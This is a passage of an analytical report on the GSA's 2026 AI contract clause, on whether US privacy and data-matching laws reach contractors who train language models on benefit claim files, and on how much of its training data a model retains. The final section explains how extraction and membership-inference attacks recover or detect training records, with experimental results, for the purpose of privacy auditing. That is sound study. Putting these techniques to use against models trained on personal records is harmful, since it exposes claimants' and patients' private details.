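The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buying agency, turned the policy into contract language. It negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, including the Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of commercial products and services. GSA released its first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on 6 March 2026, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

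The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went much further than M-25-22. It covered all AI systems and prohibited "training, fine-tuning, or otherwise improving" any AI model with government data, including models that third parties operate. It also barred contractors from using the data to inform their marketing, sales or other business decisions. Under its terms, the vendor's engineers in the Social Security example could not have studied rejected summaries to improve the product for other customers.

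The definition of government data was just as broad. It covered the prompts and documents that officials entered, the system's answers, logs, anonymised data and synthetic data. Because it also covered corrections and annotations, a vendor hosting a tool like Colorado's could not have kept the adjudicators' edits for its next product. The definition excluded only technical measurements, such as processing times, that contained no government data or information about how the government used the system.

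The government would own its data and every "custom development", which included models tuned for the agency, configurations and workflows. The company would keep its underlying system and base model. It would have to reserve the tuned model for the government and could not benefit from it in any other work. When the contract ended, the company would have to delete the data and the tuned model, including copies, backups and derivatives, and certify the deletion in writing.

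Fine-tuning for the agency's own use was presumably still allowed, even though the draft's list of prohibited uses included fine-tuning without exception. The draft licensed contractors to use government data to perform the contract's specific requirements, and its rules on who owns tuned models would make little sense if all fine-tuning were banned.

Two other provisions weakened the ban. The contracting officer could authorise further uses in writing, so one official could permit commercial training. The agency and the company could also agree, when the agency placed an order, to revise the whole paragraph containing the ban. The draft set no criteria for either decision and gave the people in the records no say.

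### Industry's objections

Companies objected to the draft's scope and the government's ownership claims. The law firm Baker Botts argued that the ownership terms went "far beyond standard government data rights". Companies that develop software under federal contracts usually keep ownership and give the government a licence. The complaint is reasonable for a workflow that a company could have designed for any customer, but weaker for a model tuned on disability claims, because much of that model's value would come from information that applicants had to supply.

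GSA published a second draft on 17 June 2026 and invited comments until 3 August, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The draft applied only to large language models. It still banned training, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), but it gave contractors more protection. GSA dropped its demand for a licence to use a contractor's AI for any lawful government purpose. The draft also protected "background data", material the contractor already owned, and required the government to give notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause.

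The June draft also extended the duties to other companies in the supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explained that these included developers, operators, integrators and service providers, some of which might have no direct contract with the government. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer of such a model may never learn that an agency uses it. For example, the Colorado researchers tuned Meta's Llama model inside the state's own cloud, and Meta did not need to see any claims.

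BSA, a software industry group, wanted to limit the clause to developers of language models and exclude retrieval mechanisms and knowledge bases. Excluding retrieval mechanisms and knowledge bases would have created a serious gap. The database behind Nevada's unemployment appeals tool, for example, holds claimants' information even if nobody has trained a model on it.

More than 75 comments arrived over the summer. Many concerned other matters, such as the use of open-source models and a requirement for ideological neutrality. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia offered the most useful principle for data protection: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA took much the same approach in the final version.

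### The final clause

GSA issued the final text on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a clause that is narrower in most respects than the March draft.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI system | Large language models | Large language models that the government is buying, including document tools in which they are a material feature |
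| Subcontractors and suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider it uses | Duties extend to developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties extend to subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data |
| Deletion at the end | Data, custom developments and derivatives | Data and custom developments | Data, custom developments and derivatives, with tuned model weights named |
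| Proof of deletion | Written certification | Certification | Written documentation |

The final clause almost certainly still restricts training. None of the changes since June that Will lists loosens the ban. The final text also lets companies that provide hosting, technical support, security or maintenance see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract, and hosting one agency's chatbot does not require a company to train a product for other customers. But if the contracting officer can still authorise other uses, as in March, the agency can still consent to training.

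The final clause compromises on ownership. It protects more of what companies bring to the job, because background data now includes intellectual property developed independently of the contract. But a model tuned on disability claims under the contract falls outside that definition and would most naturally count as a custom development, which the company must give up when the contract ends.

The deletion terms are more specific than in the March draft. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post advising private companies to borrow parts of the clause, quotes a list of what the contractor must destroy: "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent passages of text, and retrieval tools use them with indexes to find relevant documents. A company therefore cannot comply by deleting the uploaded files and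 keeping the searchable copy or the tuned model. The list also suggests that GSA did not give BSA the exclusion it wanted for retrieval.

The agency can direct otherwise in writing. To continue using a tuned model it paid for, it must obtain a copy or order the company to keep the model before deletion begins.

The change from certification to documentation may stem from a rule that GSA regulations cannot require certifications from contractors unless a federal statute allows it. GSA (2026) restated that rule in the January version of the memo that introduced its regulatory changes. Documentation could be more informative than a signed statement if it lists each model, index and backup, but a company could also supply just a one-line record that a job had finished. Zava therefore sensibly recommends agreeing on the format before signing.

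The final clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking. If a vendor's standard terms let it train on logged conversations and the clause forbids this, the clause prevails. The clause also covers language-model features in document and productivity software, some of which M-25-22 leaves out.

### What falls outside the clause

The final clause covers only language models, which excludes many systems that learn from administrative records. Flow Health's plan for veterans' records and South Korea's face recognition project did not depend on language models, so equivalent contracts would probably fall outside the clause. The March draft would have covered both. Agencies buying such systems must still follow M-25-22, which restricts training more narrowly.

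The exclusion for contractors' internal use may be just as important. Clause 552.239-7001 does not apply if a company uses a language model only on its own systems and the government neither receives nor uses the tool, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. For example, an agency might hire a consultancy to review 100,000 disability claims for errors, and the consultancy might run the claims through its own model and deliver a written report. If it later trained that model on the claims, it apparently would not break the clause, because the agency bought a review, not an AI system. Other contract terms or privacy law might still forbid the training.

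The exclusion has a practical reason, since staff at almost any contractor may now use AI to draft an email or check a spreadsheet, and applying every duty in the clause to those tools would be expensive. But the exclusion depends on who uses the tool, and it should depend on what data goes into it. GSA applied Nvidia's principle to subcontractors and would have done better to apply it here too.

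The final clause added a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works or support conclusions about its nonpublic activities, such as a log showing that investigators had suddenly begun asking about one company. The definition protects the government's secrets, but applicants have to rely on the general protection for data that officials submit to the system.

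### Who can enforce it

A contractor that materially violates the clause must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours. Secretly training a commercial model on disability claims would surely be a material violation. The government may suspend its use of the language model at any time, whereas under the June draft a suspension lasted only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. The government can also end the contract for cause.

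The contractor may owe only a modest amount after such a termination. Its liability for decommissioning costs, the expense of removing its system, is capped at 25 per cent of the value of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. The cap does not by its terms limit other damages for breach of contract, but the government would have to prove those. GSA's March draft had made contractors liable for decommissioning costs only if they broke the rules on ideological neutrality, and had attached no comparable payment to misuse of data.

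Violations are harder to detect than to punish. The government may run its own automated tests on the system it uses, but a company that breaks the ban would most likely train a different model, which the agency never sees. The contracting officer therefore relies heavily on the company's own notice, its records and its subcontractors' attestations of compliance. The prime contractor must use its best efforts to check those subcontractors, but it does not have to guarantee that none of them will misuse the data.

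A disability applicant has no evident way to enforce the clause. In general, only the parties to a contract and outsiders they clearly meant to benefit can sue over it. GSA wrote the terms around the government's ownership of the data, so an applicant would have trouble showing that the terms were meant to create a personal right. The 72-hour notice goes to the contracting officer, so the applicant might never learn of a violation. An employee of the contractor might be able to sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act if the company lied to get paid, but any money would go to the government and the employee.

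Enforcement therefore depends on an agency that may have reasons not to act. It might rely on the software to pay benefits, or be embarrassed that it supplied the records. And if the agency consented to the training in a way the contract allows, the training did not breach the contract.

### How far the rules reach

According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended the clause for contracts that agencies across the government use, so it affects more than GSA's own purchases. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November 2026. But an agency that buys AI through its own contract does not have to use the clause. Without it, the purchase is covered by M-25-22 and whatever terms the agency negotiates.

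GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, an approved departure from its published regulations for a whole group of contracts. The deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. GSA had set no date for the rulemaking when it issued the clause. New contracts must include the clause where it applies, but contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing ones. Changing an existing contract also requires what GSA calls "appropriate consideration", meaning the government may have to give the company something in return for accepting the ban.

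No equivalent clause applies across the whole government. The rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation removed an older privacy provision for technology contracts and the standard clause on privacy or security safeguards. According to the law firm Sheppard Mullin, the rules on basic security for contractors' information systems cover those subjects better. Security rules help keep outsiders away from the records, but they do not govern how a contractor with authorised access may use them.

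States negotiate their own terms. Nevada's employment agency described a ban on other uses of the state's appeals data. As described, the ban is simpler than M-25-22 and leaves fewer gaps, because it applies whether or not the other use counts as training and whether or not the resulting model is for sale.

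## Whether the 1974 and 1988 laws cover a contractor that trains a model

Suppose a federal benefits agency holds two million old claim files, which its staff look up by claimant number. The files contain application forms, medical letters, wage details and the agency's decisions. The agency gives a copy to a contractor to tune a language model that will draft decisions and flag possible fraud. The contractor tunes the model on its own servers and will return the files afterwards, but it wants to keep the tuned model. The contract predates M-25-22 and GSA's 2026 clause, and has no terms on training.

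Lawyers have to judge a contract to train a model by older disputes about letters, databases and shared drives. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020), a guide to court decisions on the 1974 Act, collects many of them.

### Handing over the files

Sending the contractor a copy is almost certainly a disclosure, so the Privacy Act requires each claimant's written consent or an exception. Under OMB's 1975 guidelines, an agency discloses a record by transferring it or granting access to it.

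The contractor could reply that only software processed the files and nobody read them, citing *Smith v. VA* (2007), in which a federal court in Oklahoma defined disclosing as exposing something to view. But that case concerned an employee who had apparently opened a colleague's file without permission, whereas this agency deliberately sent its files to another organisation. *Using AI to Improve the Government—Without Violating the Privacy Act* (Frazier, 2025) argues that entering personal information into an AI system is likely a disclosure because the company behind the system gains access to it, but considers it a closer question if the model runs on the government's own computers.

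If the agency relies on applicants' signatures as consent, the form they signed must state at least the general purposes of disclosure or the types of recipient, because OMB's guidelines rule out open-ended consent. A form that predates language models is unlikely to mention training one. Implied consent is also not enough. In the litigation that became *Doe v. Chao*, the trial court rejected the government's argument that coal miners who gave their Social Security numbers to claim benefits had agreed to the numbers appearing on hearing notices.

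Without consent, the agency needs an exception to share records with a contractor. The need-to-know exception refers to an agency's own officers and employees, but some courts have extended it to contractors who do an employee's work. They have let the Postal Service show a worker's medical file to a contract doctor and the Transportation Security Administration send a worker's sample to an outside laboratory. Other courts have refused to extend the exception. Two trial courts in the 1980s reached opposite results on nearly identical facts, according to the Department of Justice.

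In the cases that allowed disclosure, the contractor generally needed one person's record to deal with that person. But the contractor tuning the model needs the records of two million people and will make no decisions about any of them. The agency's best answer is that its own engineers would need the same files for the same job, so it should not matter whether the agency or a contractor employs the people doing it.

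That is a reasonable defence of the tuning, but it does not justify the contractor keeping the model, because improving a company's product is not an agency duty. In *Parks v. IRS* (1980), an appeals court held that employees had a viable claim when the tax agency disclosed which of them had not bought savings bonds so that they could be asked to buy some. The contracting agency would also have to explain why it needs all two million files. Judge Cote's 2026 ruling on personnel records held that modernising a system does not necessarily require access to personal information. The Colorado team tuned its model on only 46,000 examples.

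### Publishing a routine use

The other likely exception is routine use, which requires a published notice. Agencies commonly publish routine uses that let contractors see records for agency work, and adding another is easy. The Department of Agriculture added one routine use to 12 systems of records at once so that it could check payments through the Treasury's Do Not Pay system (Federal Register, 2026). An agency must consider public comments on such a notice but does not have to answer them, according to APDU's *Primer on the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026).

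An agency could also mention training explicitly. PolicyRisk's *USPS Updates Privacy Records for Safer Online Mail Handling*, a website summary of a Postal Service notice, describes a chat assistant whose users can volunteer their conversations for future model training. Postal employees can apparently decline, but the benefits agency's claimants could not, because a routine use does not require their agreement.

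The wording of a routine use matters because courts hold agencies to it. In *Cooper v. FAA*, the case about pilots' medical records, the trial judge found that the published routine use allowed disclosure only when a record indicated a possible violation of law, which the records of 45,000 pilots did not. So a routine use for contractors "performing agency work" would cover the tuning more easily than the contractor's later products. However, courts often defer to an agency's reading of its own notice, so a court might accept a loosely worded one.

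The appeals courts for the western states and for Washington, D.C. also require the agency to give people actual notice of the routine use when it collects their information. This is a problem for old files, because forms that people completed ten years ago could not have included a routine use for AI that the agency publishes this year. Claimants anywhere in the country can sue in Washington, so the D.C. rule matters nationally.

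The agency might still argue that its old forms gave enough notice. In *Stafford v. SSA* (2006), a court in California accepted forms that referred applicants only generally to notices in the *Federal Register*. On that view, a form might give enough notice even of a use the agency had not yet thought of, and the requirement would then have little effect.

The choice of exception also affects what claimants can find out, because the agency must log a routine use but not need-to-know access.

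### The contractor's copy

Subsection (m) applies the Privacy Act to a contractor only if the contractor operates a system of records. Here, the benefits agency still runs its own claims database, and the contractor has only a copy. The contractor would argue that it operates a model-building project, and that holding some records temporarily does not make the project a system of records.

Two rulings help the contractor. In *Boggs* (1996), a court held that subsection (m) did not apply to a community agency because it was not in the business of keeping records for federal agencies. In *Koch v. Schapiro* (2011), another court held that a contract to investigate employees' discrimination complaints was not a contract to design or develop a system of records, even though investigators handle personal information. *Koch* concerned a claim under disability law, so it is limited authority on the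 Privacy Act.

The best argument that the 1974 law covers the contractor comes from the government's standard contract language. The Department of Justice notes that the Federal Acquisition Regulation defines operating a system of records as performing "any of the activities associated with maintaining" it, including the "collection, use, and dissemination of records". Training is a use of records. If the contractor also keeps the files indexed by claimant number and looks some up to correct errors, it is doing much the same work as the agency's own records staff. If it converts everything into an unindexed collection of text, it has a better case that the law does not cover it, but the claimants are no better protected.

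The argument for applying subsection (m) is stronger while the contractor holds the files. Once it has returned them and kept only the model, the contractor can argue that it no longer operates a system of records.

Standard clauses put these duties into contracts. Clause 52.224-1 notifies the contractor that the Privacy Act applies, and clause 52.224-2 requires compliance with the Act. An agency must include both when the contract calls for designing, developing or operating a system of records. The second clause applies only to systems and work that the contract specifically identifies. An agency that describes the job as "AI services" and names no system could therefore leave the contractor with no duty under that clause.

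Clause 52.224-3 is easier to trigger. It requires privacy training for contractor employees who have access to a system of records or otherwise handle personal information. A May 2026 Federal Register notice describes the records of initial and annual training that contractors must keep. The contractor's engineers would need this privacy training before working on the claim files, but the clause does not address whether they may train a commercial model on the information in them.

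Even if subsection (m) applies, it does not settle whether the contractor may keep the model. It subjects the contractor to the Act's security duties and criminal penalties, but the Act regulates disclosure much more closely than use. The contractor could even cite (m) to argue that a company subject to the agency's rules should also count as an insider under the need-to-know exception. The text gives this argument weak support, because it treats contractors as agency employees only for criminal penalties.

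### Whether training is compatible with deciding claims

If the agency relies on routine use, the training must be compatible with the purpose of collection, and appeals courts have interpreted "compatible" differently.

In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), navy investigators had sent records about a Marine Corps reservist to his civilian employer, the immigration service. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states held that the purposes of collecting and disclosing the records had to show "some meaningful degree of convergence", and that relevance to the recipient was not enough.

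Four years later, the appeals court in Washington suggested that, in ordinary usage, a new purpose is compatible if it would not frustrate the original one. That case was about giving information to a postal workers' union, and the court acknowledged that a stricter test might suit other cases. OMB accepts uses that are functionally equivalent to the original use, or otherwise necessary and proper.

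A model that drafts decisions for the same benefit should pass either court's test. A model that flags fraud probably passes too, since the agency collected the information to pay the right people the right amount. A claimant could object that the agency collected her information to decide her claim, and did so years ago. Norway's regulator took a similar view of sick-leave records, but American courts have tended to define the purpose by programme rather than by individual claim, which favours the agency.

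The contractor's plan to keep the model for its own business is much harder to defend. It should fail under *Britt*, because selling software has little in common with paying benefits. *Stafford* supports that conclusion. In that case, a Social Security employee had told California's child protection service about the mental illness of a person suspected of abuse, and the court found this incompatible with deciding disability claims. Earning money for a software company is surely at least as remote from that purpose as protecting a child is.

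The Washington court's looser test is less predictable. The contractor could argue that its product does not interfere with anyone's benefits. The claimants' best reply is that people give less complete answers when their records are reused this way, which frustrates the agency's purpose, but they would need evidence that this happens.

The agency judges compatibility when it sends the files, which leaves another gap. If it sends them only for tuning and the contractor later decides to build a product, the agency may have complied with the Act, and the contract governs the contractor's change of plan.

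### Whether the model is a record

A model's parameters do not resemble a system of records. They have no entries for individual claimants, and the software uses all or most of them to process every claim.

Courts have read the definition of a system of records narrowly. In *York v. McHugh* (2012), an agency kept an employee's medical information on a shared drive, and she found it by searching for her own name. The court held that the drive was not a system of records because the agency did not use it to retrieve people's information by name. An appeals court had already said in *McCready v. Nicholson* (2006) that the agency itself must do the retrieving. A model would therefore not become an agency system of records if the contractor's customers extracted a claimant's details by typing her name. The Department of Justice acknowledges the long-standing criticism that agencies can avoid the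 Act by not filing records under names.

Claimants have a better argument based on the fraud flags. The appeals court in *Henke*, the 1996 case on retrieval, told judges to consider why the agency gathered the information as well as how it finds it, and said that privacy concerns are "at their zenith" when the purpose is investigation. If investigators regularly entered claimants' names and the model produced facts about them from the old files, a court might treat the model and its interface together as a system of records. A model that only scores the current claim would not qualify under this reasoning.

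If the agency stores a model's score under a claimant's number, such as "possible fraud: 87 per cent", that score is a record in a system of records. The claimant can generally ask to see it, unless the agency has exempted investigative files, and the agency must keep it accurate enough to be fair to her.

To object when the contractor takes the model away, claimants do not have to prove that the model is a system of records. In *Jacobs v. National Drug Intelligence Center* (2005), an appeals court held that a new document was protected because it contained damaging information copied from a protected record. By analogy, handing over a model that can reproduce a claimant's diagnosis discloses information from her file. The analogy fails if the model retained only a general pattern, such as that claims with missing wage slips often need a follow-up question, because handing it over would then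 disclose nothing about her.

This approach ties the law to what other people can learn about the claimant, so it is better than asking whether parameters resemble a filing cabinet. But she would have to rely on technical evidence that the contractor controls.

### Training and the matching rules

OMB's guidance on the 1988 Act lists four elements of a benefit match: a computerised comparison, a covered group of people, a federal benefit programme and a matching purpose. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022) explains that all four must be present. Tuning a model on the agency's own claim files involves a covered group and a federal benefit programme, but it is not a match because it does not compare the files with a second set of records.

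To improve the fraud flags, the agency could give the model examples of false claims, which it could find by comparing the two million claims with another agency's wage records. That comparison looks very much like a typical match under the 1988 law. The agency would say that it was building a tool, not checking anyone's eligibility. It would also cite the exclusion for research projects whose specific data may not be used to decide an individual's case.

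The exclusion applies if the agency uses the comparison only to label training examples, but not if staff try to recover overpayments they notice in the old claims. Without the exclusion, the agency needs a matching agreement that requires the contractor to return or destroy the matched records, but the Act doesn't address destroying a model trained on them.

The agency has at least two easier ways around the matching rules:

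- It could buy the second dataset. Ortiz notes that the 1988 Act does not cover federal matches with nongovernment parties and data, so labelling the claims with a credit bureau's income estimates would need no matching agreement.
- It could be part of Health and Human Services. A later amendment excludes matches by that department's secretary or inspector general concerning potential fraud, waste and abuse.

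The finished tool may also fall outside the rules if it flags claims using only patterns it learned from old matches, because it then makes no new comparison. If it instead checks each new claim against another agency's wage database, it performs what Congress called front-end verification, which compares one applicant's details with a separate set of records. The committees that considered the 1988 Act expected it to cover such checks, but GAO found in 2014 that agencies disagreed about single-record queries and that OMB's guidance was unclear.

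The 1988 Act's rules on verification and notice protect a person claiming benefits after a match but not after a prediction. After a prediction, she has only the benefit programme's own appeal rules and her constitutional right to fair procedure. Yet a prediction is weaker evidence, because a match at least finds an entry that seems to be about her.

### Who can sue, and for what

A claimant who learns that the contractor kept the model may be able to sue. The Act allows civil claims over matters such as an agency's refusal to show or correct a record, and also when an agency breaks any other part of the Act in a way that adversely affects someone, including by an unlawful disclosure. Frazier thinks civil claims over AI use are probably unavailable, but that view overlooks the second, broader ground.

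She would have to sue the agency. The Department of Justice reports that courts generally refuse to hear Privacy Act suits against contractors, even when subsection (m) applies. In *Repetto v. Magellan Health Services* (2013), the court reasoned that Congress had extended the Act's requirements to contractors but not its remedies. The 1993 *General Electric* ruling is a rare exception because it treated the company as an agency.

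The claimant must then prove an intentional or wilful disclosure and a financial loss. Courts accept circumstantial evidence of disclosure but not speculation. One trial court held that if an agency destroyed evidence to defeat a claim, it would presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the agency. Financial loss is the greater obstacle, because training a model on a claimant's file does not usually cost her anything. ACUS notes that she has two years to sue from when a reasonable person should have known of the violation. A contractor could keep a model for longer than that without claimants seeing any sign of it, so courts might disagree about when the two years began.

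A claimant whom the model wrongly flags is in a stronger position. If the agency stops her payments, she has lost money, and she can argue that it relied on an inaccurate record. She would still have to show that the agency acted wilfully, perhaps by ignoring tests that showed a high error rate. She would also have to appeal the decision separately, because she could not use the privacy suit to prove that she was entitled to the benefit. Her privacy claim would concern the use of the model and would not depend on whether the training was lawful.

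Claimants who want a court to stop the arrangement could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, as the federal workers' unions did. They would have to sue while there is still an agency decision that the court could set aside.

Prosecutors could charge the contractor directly. If subsection (m) applies, the contractor's employees face the same penalties as officials for wilful disclosure. Even if it does not, a contractor that asked for the files "for tuning" while secretly planning a commercial product might be guilty of obtaining them under false pretences. But the maximum fine of $5,000 would not deter a company that expected to earn millions from the model.

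### Tax, census and statistical records

Claim files often include information from other parts of government, and some of it has much stronger protection.

Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, the main law on tax confidentiality, bars disclosure of tax returns and related information unless the code itself allows it. An agency cannot create an exception by publishing a notice. For certain benefit programmes, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may supply income data, but only to determine eligibility or the correct amount of benefit. Tuning a model on closed claims is hard to justify as either purpose. Another provision lets contractors see tax information for services such as processing and programming, but only for tax administration.

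The remedies are also stronger than those in the Privacy Act. Unauthorised disclosure can be a felony with up to five years in prison. Taxpayers can sue over negligent as well as deliberate disclosures and recover at least $1,000 for each without proving a loss. In some cases they can sue a person outside government directly.

Section 6103 protects information that comes through the IRS. If a claimant attached her own copy of a tax return to her application, the agency did not receive it from the IRS, so the Privacy Act is probably her main protection.

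The Census Act limits the purpose even more strictly. The Census Bureau may use people's answers only for statistics, and only sworn staff may see individual responses. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court found an "explicit congressional intent to preclude all disclosure" of raw census data. A contractor with sworn staff might train a model inside the bureau to estimate missing answers, but it could not use the same data to tune a benefits model.

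The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) applies a similar rule to information that other agencies collect under a promise to use it only for statistics. The promise also binds contractors acting as the agency's agents, and wilful disclosure is punishable by up to five years in prison. Statistical use under CIPSEA excludes any use of identifiable data that affects a particular person's rights or benefits, so it clearly excludes drafting benefit decisions.

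A claimant's annual income can therefore have quite different protection depending on whether she wrote it on a benefit form, the IRS sent it to the agency, or she reported it in a government survey.

### Changing the facts

Three changes to the contract alter the results. In the table, "covers" means a rule applies to the use and restricts it, though an exception may still permit it. "Missing" means the rule does not apply to the use. The column for removed identifiers assumes that nobody can link the files back to claimants.

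| Rule | Contractor keeps the model | Identifiers removed first | Model kept for the agency alone | Model sold to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act consent rule, for the files | Covers | Missing | Covers | Covers |
| Compatibility test, if the agency relies on routine use | Covers | Missing | Covers | Covers |
| Privacy Act consent rule, for the model | Arguably covers | Missing | Missing | Arguably covers |
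| Rights to see and correct records, for the model | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Provision (m) and clause 52.224-2 | Arguably covers | Missing | Arguably covers | Arguably covers |
| Ban on selling names and addresses | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 1988 Act, training on claims alone | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| 1988 Act, another agency's records added | Arguably covers | Arguably covers | Arguably covers | Arguably covers |
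| Section 6103, for data from the IRS | Covers | Covers | Covers | Covers |
| Census Act and CIPSEA, for data collected under them | Covers | Arguably covers | Covers | Covers |

Removing identifiers has the largest effect on whether the Privacy Act applies. According to APDU, a file that contains someone's age, sex, ZIP code and medical history is not a Privacy Act record if its only label is a random number that no longer links to a person. The agency could then give the contractor all two million files without getting consent, relying on a routine use or logging the disclosure. If the agency keeps a key that links the numbers to names, the files may still be records.

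Claim files are hard to de-identify because they are full of free text. A letter that describes an unusual accident at a named factory can identify its writer even after her name is deleted. Stuessy describes OMB's warning about a "mosaic effect", in which someone identifies a person by combining harmless-looking data with other sources. The Privacy Act's definitions take little account of this risk. Tax law is stricter. In *Church of Scientology v. IRS* (1987), the Supreme Court held that deleting a taxpayer's identity from tax information does not by itself remove the information's protection.

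The agency's case for need-to-know access is strongest if the contractor hands over the model and keeps nothing, because everything the contractor did served an agency duty. The agency could strengthen that case further by having the contractor work inside the agency's own systems. The agency would probably also have to complete a privacy impact assessment under the E-Government Act of 2002, which records what information the agency uses, why, and with whom it shares it. Claimants could read the assessment, but they still could not refuse the use of their records.

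If the contractor sells the model to employers who contest claims, few people would call that purpose compatible with the one for which the files were collected. An agency that knew of the plan when it sent the files would probably have broken the Privacy Act. If it did not know, the claimants would have to base their case on the sale and show that the model reveals something from their files. A model that reveals nothing about any one claimant could still help employers defeat later claims, and neither the 1974 nor the 1988 Act clearly forbids selling it.

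## What a trained model keeps of the records, and whether it can be deleted

Whether the benefits agency's contractor may keep its model depends partly on how much of the two million claim files someone could recover from it. Engineers can test how much a model has memorised by extraction, which recovers text from a training record, or by membership inference, which establishes only that a particular record was in the training data.

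### How the attacks work

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing among the most likely. An attacker who knows how a claimant's letter begins can enter that text and have the model continue it. If a phone number came next in the letter and the model has memorised it, those digits will get a far higher probability than any others. An attacker without the opening text can have the model write thousands of passages, then use membership inference to pick out those that came from the training data.

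Membership inference works because training reduces a model's error on the examples it learns from. The attacker runs a record through the model and compares the error with the error on similar records that the developer never used. An unusually low error suggests that the record was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive. If an agency trained a model only on records of suspected fraud, membership would reveal that the claimant was a suspect. The test could also help her prove that a contractor used her file.

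Researchers usually report two scores. The AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detection rate, as used here, is the share of training records the attack identifies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of outside records.

### Experiments on health records

The most direct evidence comes from *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), in which Li, Qian and colleagues tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, without removing names. After tuning, the model's first suggested diagnosis was right for 54.8 per cent of new patients, up from 48.6 per cent.

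The team then gave the model the opening of each training record. The model's continuations contained 3,192 identifying details that also appeared in the patient's file, including 901 names and 2,212 dates or ages. Some ages may have matched by chance, and the team's example of a name is a doctor's signature, which could recur across many files. A manual review of 200 outputs found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as drug use. Removing identifiers with software before training would therefore have left some of this material in the records.

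The attack worked much better when the attacker already had more of the record. Given 50 tokens, the tuned model copied at least 30 tokens in a row in 2.3 per cent of cases, but given 500 tokens it did so in 28 per cent. The untuned model did so in 7 per cent of cases when given 500 tokens, probably because medical notes share many stock phrases.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, found much weaker memorisation in a small model trained from scratch on the coded histories of 228,508 hospital patients. In one test, they attached a random label, A or B, to the end of each history. Nothing in a patient's medical past predicts the label, so the model can recover it only from memory. The AUC was 0.549 for training patients, slightly better than guessing, and 0.5 for other patients. The team also deliberately overtrained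 a model on 1,000 patients to check that the test could detect memorisation, and that model recovered nearly every label.

They also entered just enough of each patient's history to single that patient out, and had the original model generate the rest. For patients diagnosed with depression, the best version of the model produced that diagnosis in 16.4 per cent of attempts when the patient was in the training data and 16.8 per cent when the patient was not. The prompts were short, so longer ones might have revealed more.

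The Yale model was far larger, was trained on fewer people's records, and used free text instead of codes. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. Benefit claims are more like the Yale records because they also contain many letters and notes.

A model can also guess correctly about a patient by predicting well, without recalling the patient's record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that inferred HIV from a low count of one type of immune cell, which is a medically reasonable inference. The same model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of its simulated histories for a 48-year-old whose prompt included little except a history of falls. The team flagged that case for further investigation because the prompt gave no obvious reason for the prediction. Prompts with only age and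 sex revealed little about patients' sensitive diagnoses.

### What raises and lowers leakage

Repetition makes training data much easier to extract from a model. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, each appearing between one and 50 times. The attacker knew the text before each one. A follow-up test on one model used the same 50 secrets at every repetition level. The attack recovered none of them when they appeared once, 36 per cent when they appeared five times and 90 per cent when they appeared ten times. Results differed widely between models, and almost nothing could be recovered from one of the four at ten repetitions.

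A person who renews a claim every year gives the same phone number each time, so people with the longest histories on benefits are probably the most exposed. Deleting duplicate files would only partly help. In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), a near-copy contributed up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and standard deduplication methods left near-copies in place.

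Leakage also rises with the number of passes through the data. In *Tab-MIA*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) tuned a model on American census income records, and the AUC of their best attack rose from 0.55 after one pass to 0.72 after three. Leakage also depends on how developers write a table as text. On housing data, the AUC reached 0.93 when each row listed column names and values, but no attack exceeded 0.62 when the same table was in HTML.

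Evidence on low-rank adaptation, the tuning method used in Colorado, is mixed. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a detection rate of 83 per cent after tuning all of a model's parameters, but only 1.5 per cent after low-rank adaptation. However, Noor and colleagues recovered most of the heavily repeated secrets after low-rank adaptation, and German and colleagues also used a version of the method. An agency should not rely on it as a privacy safeguard.

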